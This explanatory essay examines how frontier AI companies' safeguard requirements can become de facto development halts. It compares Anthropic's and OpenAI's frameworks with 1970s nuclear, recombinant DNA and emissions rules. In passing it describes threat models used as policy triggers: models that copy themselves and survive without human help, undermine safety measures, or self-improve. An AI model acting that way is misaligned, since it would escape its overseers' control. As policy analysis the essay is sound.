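# Safeguard requirements that halt AI development when no adequate safeguard exists

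## How a safeguard requirement can amount to a stop

A safeguard requirement is a rule in an AI developer's safety policy that lets the company train, use or release a model with some dangerous ability only if it has certain protections in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy built on such rules in September 2023. Two years later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies.

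Most of these policies sort dangerous abilities into levels and require stronger protections at each higher level. For the highest levels, companies have tended either to leave the protections unspecified or to name ones that nobody yet knows how to provide. Taken literally, a rule like that leaves the company no permitted way to continue development.

### A model that could help make a weapon

The usual example, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and elsewhere, is a model that could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace that expertise would make the knowledge available to everyone who wants to make one.

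The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer whose author helped develop the ideas behind such rules, works through the case in detail. It sets the threshold at a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to its notes, this person has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance is roughly more than 10 percent.

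That line is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers a requirement for safeguards. Safeguards are protections against misuse, theft or loss of control of the model. The primer gives two for this case. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Secure storage matters because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can train away its refusals.

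A tier is a threshold together with the safeguards required above it. OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two tiers for biology. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

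### The form of the rule

The general form of the biology rule is *if a model has capability X, do not do Z unless safeguard Y is in place.* Policy writers call such rules "if-then commitments", though "conditional requirement" is a plainer name.

A safeguard requirement may block training, internal use or release, and its effect depends on which. A company that may not release a model can still use it in-house and train its successor. At OpenAI's High tier for biology, the safeguards against misuse must be ready before external release. The High tier for cybersecurity also requires safeguards before large-scale internal use, and the Critical tiers require them during development. Development can stop temporarily, as in the two-week pause in one kind of training that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. According to OpenAI's *Safety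 overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach the Critical tier in cybersecurity.

In symbols, the rule is (X and not-Y) → not-Z. If nobody can supply Y, then not-Y is true and the rule reduces to X → not-Z, meaning *if a model has capability X, do not do Z*. This is a de facto halt, a stop that follows from a conditional requirement because the required safeguard is unavailable. The Carnegie primer likewise concludes in its example that a developer that cannot manage the two protections should not deploy the model or even store it. Since a company cannot train a model without storing it, the primer adds that this likely means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs that a model is approaching the threshold.

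Under the same formula, a company that wants to do Z but lacks Y will be under pressure to find that the model does not have X, or to settle for a weaker Y, since either would let it comply. Anthropic has acknowledged both pressures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that the burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold passed gave it an incentive not to do so. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it could have defined its higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

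### Undefined and infeasible safeguards

A required safeguard can be undefined, meaning nobody has specified it, or infeasible, meaning it has been specified but the developer cannot achieve it with the means available. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and left the later levels, in the company's words, "largely undefined". Anthropic's example of an infeasible safeguard is the top security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. RAND judged that level "currently not possible".

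To fill in an undefined safeguard, a company has to write a document, which it can do quickly if it isn't careful about the content. An infeasible safeguard takes engineering, money and sometimes outside help; RAND expected its top level to need assistance from the national security community. An undefined safeguard may also turn out to be infeasible once a company defines it honestly.

When a rule requires a safeguard that is defined but infeasible, there is little doubt that the company must halt, because it cannot meet the standard. Whether it must also halt when the safeguard is undefined depends on how one interprets the missing definition.

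On the strict reading, "safeguard Y is in place" means that a standard for this tier exists and the company meets it. Because no standard exists, the company cannot meet one and must stop. On the permissive reading, the same words mean that the company meets every requirement the policy specifies for the tier. Because the policy specifies none, the company automatically meets them all. Both inferences are valid, because a claim about every item on a list is true when the list is empty, even though a claim that the list contains an item is false.

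For each Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework explicitly requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying these is enough to end that halt, but other passages require them to be working during development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the whole industry, arguing that AI companies should pause because nobody knows what mitigations are appropriate.

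The strict reading fits the purpose of a tier better. A company sets a higher threshold because it expects the safeguards below it to be inadequate there, and the threshold has no effect if the blank requires nothing extra. One decent argument for the permissive reading is that a company that wanted a halt could have written one, as OpenAI did. A blank therefore more probably means that the company intends to fill it in later, which is how Anthropic describes its own. Neither argument settles what will happen, because the company that left the blank also decides how to interpret it.

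### How a de facto halt differs from a stop line

An unconditional stop line, usually called a "red line" in AI policy, forbids a capability or activity regardless of what safeguards exist. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) places red lines and the companies' thresholds, which trigger mitigations, in one emerging field that draws on arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. A de facto halt may look exactly like a stop line on the day it takes effect, since the training run does not go ahead in either case, but differences appear later.

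A de facto halt ends when the required safeguard becomes available, which is what the people who wrote the requirement wanted. This gives the company a reason to work on the safeguard. A stop line gives no such reason, because better security won't lift it and it ends only if somebody repeals it.

Who can end a stop depends on whether it is a de facto halt or a stop line. The developer's own engineers can end a de facto halt by building a safeguard, provided that whoever judges the safeguard accepts it. If the safeguard needs a government's cooperation, that government has a veto, perhaps without having asked for one. Only the rule-maker can end a stop line, whether that is a legislature, the parties to a treaty or, for a company policy, the company.

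A company can delete either a conditional requirement or a stop line that it wrote for itself. But it can also weaken a conditional requirement without deleting it, by filling in the missing standard with one it already meets. That change looks like the completion of unfinished work, whereas removing a stop line means deleting a prohibition, which outsiders are more likely to notice. A company can also soften a rule's wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in these policies, quotes Anthropic's original statement that its scheme implied a commitment to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". According to the study, a later version replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

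Stop lines also have drawbacks. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw problems. A line set too early could block beneficial work, and the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A conditional requirement leaves more room for judgment, which also makes it easier for developers to argue their way around it.

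### An invented timeline

In this hypothetical example, a developer's policy forbids further training of any model with capability X until safeguard Y is in place. The developer interprets the policy strictly and begins work on the safeguard in month 0.

The capability arrives in month 10 and the safeguard in month 24, so the halt lasts 14 months. In general, the halt lasts from when the capability arrives until the safeguard does, and there is no halt if the safeguard comes first. If the engineers had finished the safeguard in month 9, nobody outside the company would have noticed the rule.

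Those dates assume that the engineers knew from the start what to build. If somebody must spend 6 months specifying the safeguard before building can begin, the safeguard slips to month 30 and the halt grows to 20 months. Writing the specification takes little effort, but it delays everything that follows. This is the practical case for specifying the top tiers' safeguards well before any model approaches those tiers.

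Now suppose the specification requires something only a government can provide, such as vetting staff against foreign intelligence services, and the government has not agreed to provide it. Month 30 becomes the earliest date the safeguard could be ready, and there is no expected date. The company could finish all its own work on time and still be halted indefinitely. From inside the company, this would be hard to tell from an unconditional stop line, except that the government's agreement would lift it.

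The last version of the example adds an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a requirement, usually because a competitor has gone ahead without it. In month 13, three months into the halt, a rival trains an equally capable model with no such safeguard. The clause applies, so the company drops the requirement and resumes training after a halt of 3 months. The halt would have been the same length if the safeguard had been due in month 24, in month 30 or never, because a halt with an escape clause ends when the safeguard is ready or the clause applies, whichever comes first. The effort that went into specifying Y no longer affects the length of the halt, which now depends on when the least careful serious competitor goes ahead.

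### Four questions to put to any tier

The policies are often vague about what happens if the safeguard is missing. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on whether they commit the company to put development on hold when it cannot reach the required level of protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 percent, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. Even among the top four, the wording varies a great deal. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which commits it to very little.

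Somebody has to judge whether a model has passed the threshold, because the evidence is rarely conclusive. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies did not resolve the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The timing of the judgment also affects the length of the halt. In the invented timeline, making it in month 16 instead of month 10 would cut the halt from 14 months to 8 without making the model any less dangerous. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues point out in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness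 Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) that the leadership may reject the group's advice or decide without it.

Whether a safeguard requirement amounts to a stop also depends on whether it has an escape clause, what triggers that clause, and how far the company may then lower its protections. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. A clause like that would lower the requirement without removing it, but if the requirement falls far enough, the company may already meet it and not have to stop. The triggers can also widen over time. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's first clause covered only an "extreme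 emergency", while a later version applied if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

A company can amend its own voluntary policy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds no forum where laboratories must justify their safety decisions. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but the company still writes the framework and can amend even its strictest wording. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was doing so in August 2026, when it had already determined that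 a forthcoming model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

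## Earlier rules that barred an activity until a safeguard existed

Governments made activities conditional on safeguards long before AI companies did. Three American rules from the 1970s, on new nuclear plants in California, certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and car exhaust, required safeguards that did not exist when the rules were written. The nuclear halt has lasted fifty years. The halt on experiments lasted about a year and ended when scientists produced the safeguard. Car makers never had to stop selling cars, because the government postponed the deadline.

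### California's wait for a nuclear waste site

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in 1976 the United States had no permanent place to dispose of it. That year California passed a law that bars new nuclear plants until its Energy Commission finds that "a demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists. The federal government must have approved the technology, and the disposal must be "permanent and terminal". The commission must report its finding to the state legislature, which can nullify it. A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel.

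The law defined the safeguard, but the safeguard was infeasible, and the utilities that needed it could not provide it themselves. Most of them supported the law anyway, according to the archive guide to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. They hoped to head off Proposition 15, a stricter ballot measure that voters rejected in June 1976. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, also exempts four reactors by name. All four began operating between 1983 and 1986, according to the California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020). The state's nuclear capacity therefore grew in the decade after the ban.

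Sundesert, a $3 billion nuclear plant planned near Blythe, had no exemption. San Diego Gas & Electric had bought the land in 1975 and applied to build two reactors in February 1976, before the law passed. In December 1977 the Energy Commission gave preliminary approval to a plant half the size. A month later it urged the legislature not to exempt Sundesert from the waste law, saying its objection applied to every nuclear plant. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 for an exemption, but an Assembly committee rejected it, and the project ended.

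Two other utilities sued in 1978, arguing that federal atomic energy law overrode California's rule. A district judge agreed and found that the rule had made further investment in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". The appeals court reversed that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

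The justices upheld California's conditional halt, one of the longest-lived on a dangerous technology, because they accepted the state's stated economic purpose. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, while states decide economic questions such as what kind of power plant to build. California argued that without a disposal method nobody could estimate what waste would cost, and that full storage pools might force reactors to shut. The appeals court had described the state as "concerned not with the adequacy of the method, but rather with its existence". The justices added that a state ban grounded in safety would have been invalid.

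In 1977 an environmental group asked the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that a method existed for permanently disposing of their waste. The commission refused because it judged that work on disposal was progressing and that temporary storage would be adequate in the meantime.

That progress did not produce a repository. Congress selected Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the government was supposed to begin accepting spent fuel by 1998, but the project ran into legal, technical and managerial trouble. *Checks, Balances, and Nuclear Waste* (Huber, 2017) argues that the political checks built into the waste programme obstructed it and left the country with a default policy that nobody had chosen. California's Energy Commission has never made the required finding, according to a June 2026 bill analysis (California Senate Committee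 on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *AB 2647*, 2026). The bill orders a study of new nuclear plants but leaves the ban in force. The governor announced its signing on September 30 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026).

Sundesert is good evidence that the law stopped a project in 1978, but the law should not be credited with fifty years of unbuilt reactors. American utilities built very few reactors anywhere in the following decades, including in states with no such law. The two reactors finished in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were the first built in the country in more than 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024).

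Sixteen states have restricted nuclear construction at some point since the 1970s, by the department's count, and many tied the restriction to waste disposal. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reported, and New Jersey followed in April. Connecticut has only eased its restrictions. Oregon still requires both a federal repository and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*.

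There is still no repository, so none of these states was responding to the arrival of one. New Jersey kept a waste condition but replaced an infeasible safeguard with a feasible one. Its old law required a federally approved method of waste *disposal*, which no builder could supply. The new law, as described in Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), requires safe waste *storage* that complies with federal rules, which existing plants already have.

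### Weakened bacteria for recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA researchers join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside a host, usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that the instructor of a summer course Mertz attended feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and that Mertz gave up the experiment.

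In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary pause in some recombinant DNA experiments. A central question at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 was whether to end the pause, according to the meeting's statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The scientists decided that most of the work could resume with precautions that increased with the risk. A new precaution was to use host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

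On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that barred some recombinant DNA experiments until a safeguard existed. Scientists could do lower-risk experiments in the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, but some riskier ones required a level of biological containment called EK2. The NIH had to certify each combination of host and vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the bacterium). EK2 required that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria be able to maintain the inserted DNA under conditions meant to imitate the natural environment. The NIH had not certified any combination at this level when it issued the guidelines, so scientists whose experiments needed EK2 had to wait.

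The wait was about a year, or a little over two years counting from Asilomar. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, bred a crippled strain of *E. coli*. By August 1977, the NIH had certified the strain for EK2 work and drug companies could get it from Curtiss (*Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, 1977). A memo included in an oral history at The Bancroft Library certified pBR322, which became a very widely used vector, on July 6, 1977.

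A team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, did not wait for the NIH to certify the plasmid pBR322 before using it. Yi treats this breach as a sign that the rules only weakly restrained a commercial race.

The wait was short partly because the NIH had asked for something already within reach. In December 1975, six months before the guidelines came out, it supported a workshop in La Jolla on designing and testing safer hosts and vectors. The participants said they expected some that met a high standard to be available in the near future. California's legislators had no comparable assurance about a waste repository.

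One rule in the same guidelines was closer to an outright ban. Scientists were not to release organisms containing recombinant DNA into the environment "at the present time", whatever containment they had. A later version relaxed this rule too, allowing release with the approval of the NIH and a local safety committee.

### A 90 percent cut in car emissions

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 car models to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons than the government had allowed from 1970 models. It required a similar reduction in nitrogen oxides a year later. No manufacturer had a system in production that could meet these limits. Selling a car that failed carried a penalty of up to $10,000, which was more than most cars cost.

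The Act also let a manufacturer ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year delay. The manufacturer had to show that it had tried in good faith to comply, that the technology was unavailable, and that a delay would serve the public interest or public health. EPA head William Ruckelshaus refused the first requests in May 1972. The truck maker International Harvester and the three largest car companies challenged the refusals in court.

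In International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus, decided in February 1973, the federal appeals court in Washington told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to give carmakers a delay. The EPA had predicted from the companies' test results that they could comply, but the judges thought it had not adequately defended the assumptions behind that prediction. They also weighed the harm of wrongly granting a delay, a year of somewhat dirtier new cars, against the harm of wrongly refusing one, which might shut down a large part of the industry.

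The judges doubted that the government would let that happen. They expected that if any of the three big companies failed to comply, the agency would relax the standard to a level that company could meet. They thought a company that had already retooled for the stricter standard, possibly Ford, would then suffer for having taken the law seriously.

Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973 and set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. The EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines several more times over the next four years. The original hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models, five and six years late. Congress also relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

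The safeguard still arrived roughly when Congress had wanted it. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over precious metals that turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The early converters did not achieve the full 90 percent reduction on production cars, but they cut emissions substantially, and later designs reached the target. It is hard to believe that manufacturers would have fitted converters to millions of cars by 1975 without the statute. A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that a requirement failed.

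### Control, rivals and payment

In California, the legislature could repeal the ban and the federal government could in theory provide the safeguard it required, but neither lost much by leaving things as they were, since the state could get its electricity in other ways. That has begun to change, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, attributes the recent repeals partly to rising electricity demand. The NIH, by contrast, wrote its rule, certified the safeguard and funded much of the halted research, so it had the means and a motive to end the halt. Congress had the power to stop car sales but could not tolerate the consequences. Across the three cases, a halt lasts as long as whoever can lift it loses little by keeping it. By that measure, a leading AI company resembles the car industry more than it does a California utility.

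Competition had less effect on whether these rules held than one might expect. California's rule covered every utility in the state, and a utility with its own service territory had little fear of losing customers to a bolder one. The Clean Air Act covered every company selling cars in the United States, including importers, but its deadline was still postponed. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* had the narrowest reach. They applied to research the agency supported, and privately funded companies did not have to follow them. In Europe, each country could choose between the American and British rules, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response. The DNA halt held reasonably well despite these gaps, probably because it was short, and a year's delay is a more bearable disadvantage than an indefinite one.

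It is harder to tell how much funding mattered. Nobody had to pay car makers to develop converters, because their suppliers could expect to sell one for nearly every new car. The NIH supported work on safer hosts, and biologists wanted them for their own experiments. But nuclear waste disposal had funding too. From 1983 reactor owners paid the federal government a fee on the electricity they sold, which raised billions of dollars, yet the programme produced no repository. It lacked political agreement on a site, and money does little to make up for that. An AI safeguard that depends on a government's cooperation may have the same problem.

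Comparing voluntary company policies to these earlier rules makes the policies look better than they are. In each earlier case, someone other than the regulated party wrote the rule and judged the safeguard, whereas an AI company usually does both. The triggers were also much easier to observe. It is clear whether a utility has applied to build a reactor, and a laboratory can measure exhaust in grams per mile, but experts can disagree for months about whether a model has passed a capability threshold.

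The earlier rule most like a company policy is the pause that biologists adopted in July 1974, though no law required it. As far as anyone knows, they observed it until the Asilomar conference seven months later. They had no product to sell, although Yi notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The breach in San Francisco came a little over two years later, when a product, insulin, was at stake.

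## 2023: the first company policies leave their highest tiers blank

Anthropic and OpenAI were selling access to chatbots when they wrote rules for themselves in 2023, whereas the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 had no product to sell. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. Under either policy, the company might have to stop training its most capable models until it had adequate safeguards, but neither company specified what those safeguards would be.

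### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures dealt with the danger of merely possessing a model, since someone could steal it, so Anthropic had to have them in place before training the model. Deployment measures dealt with misuse by customers or Anthropic's own staff, and had to be ready before anyone used the model.

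Anthropic placed Claude 2, its newest model, at ASL-2. Claude 2 sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much help. Anthropic had promised the White House that July to do most of what ASL-2 required. The company had to protect its model weights from opportunistic attackers, train its models to refuse harmful requests, run software that flags misuse, and publish a description of each major model. It also had to test new models for signs of ASL-3 capabilities.

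A model would reach ASL-3 if it raised the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for this ability, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold by passing half of the tasks.

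The ASL-3 safeguards were much more demanding. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal it, and expensive for states to do so. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, world-class experts had to try to extract help with a catastrophic attack, for at least dozens of hours on each subject, and fail. Other companies had promised to hold such tests, but Anthropic promised not to deploy a model that hadn't passed them. It expected these requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two.

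### The blank at ASL-4

Anthropic only guessed at what would define ASL-4. A model might qualify if it became the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, if it could survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or if it could greatly boost a malicious AI programme.

Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 safeguards should make stealing the model prohibitively costly, even for a state that had help from many Anthropic employees and from the model itself. Anthropic should also be able to make a positive case that the model would not try to undermine the safety measures, and outside auditors should check the arrangements. But the company wrote that it did "not yet know the right containment or deployment measures", and that the final version would probably look quite different. It did not try to define any level above ASL-4.

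Anthropic promised in its policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its wording varied on what it would define. The policy's detailed commitments covered only the ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. In its announcement of the policy, however, Anthropic said it had committed to writing the ASL-4 *measures* before reaching ASL-3. This discrepancy left room for a later argument about whether the company had kept its word. After the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger insisted that the ASL-4 thresholds were "clearly specified", but that does not establish whether the safeguards were specified too.

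The policy was clearer about what Anthropic would do if a model reached a safety level that had not yet been defined. Anthropic would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, roughly the computing power its training would have needed without better methods. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still some way below the real threshold. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. If the danger was real, Anthropic would not resume training "until the next safety level has been defined" and the containment measures were working.

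In 2023, Anthropic took a strict approach to missing safeguards. Because ASL-4 was still undefined, the company would have had to hold back any model approaching that level until it had defined the level and then put the safeguards in place. If a model had already passed the next threshold during training, staff had to lock down its weights immediately, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic could also conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and continue.

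Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to comply. The policy committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford such a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment perhaps the most notable thing in the RSP.

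Anthropic's policy allowed one exception, for a "situation of extreme emergency". The example was a case where a rogue state or other "clearly bad actor" was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

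An ordinary competitor with a better model would not have met that description. Anthropic added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. On this wording, a pause at Anthropic would not have ended just because a less careful rival went ahead.

### OpenAI's four risk levels

OpenAI's beta framework covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In each area, OpenAI would rate a model Low, Medium, High or Critical, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating with safeguards determined what the company could do next.

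| Highest rating with safeguards | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Critical | Not allowed | Only work that improves safety |

A model rated High without safeguards could still go on sale if safeguards brought it down to Medium. OpenAI suggested that releasing it only to trusted customers might be enough. A model rated Critical without safeguards could stay in development if safeguards brought it down to High.

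Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI defined its top threshold, which it called Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help or, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. In autonomy, a Critical model might do AI research entirely by itself, which OpenAI thought could set off runaway self-improvement.

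OpenAI did not specify which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. It required whatever would lower the rating to High, and mentioned possibilities such as restricting access within the company or removing dangerous material from the training data. Defining a safeguard by its result is reasonable if the company can measure the result, but OpenAI had not settled the measurements either, and the framework's sample scorecard had "X%" in place of many of the numbers.

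At Critical, OpenAI also needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless somebody explicitly told it to. This requirement was probably infeasible in 2023. Two months earlier, Hubinger had written in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that nobody yet knew how to test reliably what a model would try to do. Researchers could test what a model was able to do, which is an easier problem.

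OpenAI illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. Staff discover a better way to prompt models and forecast that a model still in training will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive agrees, and training stops until safeguards can keep the model at High. The company finds such safeguards, an outside auditor confirms that they work, and development continues. OpenAI did not describe what would happen if it couldn't find adequate safeguards.

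The example was strict, because a forecast was enough to stop training. The wording elsewhere was looser. OpenAI could resume work on a model's capabilities once it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe, and it could do "safety-enhancing" work in the meantime. A company could describe much ordinary training as safety-enhancing, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

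In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the document existed but thought its Critical thresholds were too high. If so, OpenAI could have kept developing a dangerous model without triggering the rule. He also thought the framework depended on people honouring its spirit and not gaming its measurements.

### Who could judge, excuse or amend

Under their written policies, both companies had to stop if a required safeguard was missing. Anthropic's rule was firmer because it listed the steps for restarting, while OpenAI mostly relied on its own assurance that restarting was safe.

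Each company also judged its own models. At Anthropic, a designated officer reported to the board every quarter on whether the company was following its policy. The policy mentioned outside audits only in its guess at what ASL-4 would involve. At OpenAI, the chief executive decided whether to accept the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the board could reverse those decisions. OpenAI promised independent audits of its ratings, though its worked example included the condition that "qualified and effective auditors can be found". It also told the advisory group to treat a pause as a last resort.

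OpenAI's beta framework had no escape clause. OpenAI added the provision for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release in its 2025 framework. Anthropic's policy had an emergency exception, but the conditions were so extreme that the company would have had trouble invoking it over ordinary competition.

A narrow escape clause doesn't constrain a company much if it can change the policy. Anthropic's board could do that after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. The policy gave the trust no veto, but it required Anthropic to publish any change before it took effect. OpenAI could amend its framework by the same process it used for other safety decisions, with the chief executive deciding unless the board intervened. It promised to make those decisions visible to its board and staff, but not to the public. Neither company needed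 a regulator, customer or rival to agree to an amendment.

### Reasons for the blanks

Anthropic said it left its highest tiers blank mainly because it could not sensibly write rules for systems nobody had built. The highest biosafety level covers pathogens that already exist, so laboratories know what they are containing, whereas Anthropic compared its own task to "building the airplane while flying it". It expected detailed rules for later levels to go out of date quickly, and thought some might depend on unsolved research, such as how to show from a model's internal workings that it was unlikely to do something catastrophic. OpenAI likewise called its risk thresholds speculative.

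Anthropic also intended the blank tiers to motivate its researchers to solve the safety problems blocking further scaling, since doing so would "unlock" the next generation of models. Paul Christiano, who had been developing the idea of such policies with the testing organisation ARC Evals (later METR), made a similar case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought even preliminary policies like Anthropic's created urgency about key protections and made a pause more likely if those protections were late.

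The schedule was hard to reconcile with this purpose. Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need new research and "multiple years of advance planning", but it gave itself until it reached ASL-3 to define ASL-4, and it thought ASL-3 might be only a year or two away. To avoid a pause, it would have had to start building the security long before the definition was due, or hope that models took several years to get from ASL-3 to ASL-4.

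Hubinger offered a political reason. He argued that companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they are more likely to accept strict conditions that apply only to later models. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, includes a less flattering version. Habryka argued that because people treat such a policy as a promise, a company has reason to leave costly commitments out of it. He thought this was why Anthropic had left an IOU in place of the most important decisions. Both explanations could be true, since a company may be unable to specify a safeguard and also relieved that it doesn't have to.

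### The dispute over conditional pauses

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, thought such demands were too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to adopt that condition as a rule.

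He described how this could go well. Companies first commit to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume when it passes certain safety tests. Nobody knows how to write the tests for models that might take over from humans, so the companies leave "an explicitly empty hole" where those tests should be. Governments then turn the voluntary policies into law. By the time such models are near, researchers understand them well enough to write the missing tests. If they don't, scaling stays blocked until they do.

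Hubinger even thought this was the best way to get a complete stop, because campaigners could deliberately press for thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet". Greenblatt thought a requirement set in good faith might have nearly the same effect. He considered it quite unlikely that anyone could produce a good safety argument from a model's internal workings within five years, so requiring one would be close to a ban.

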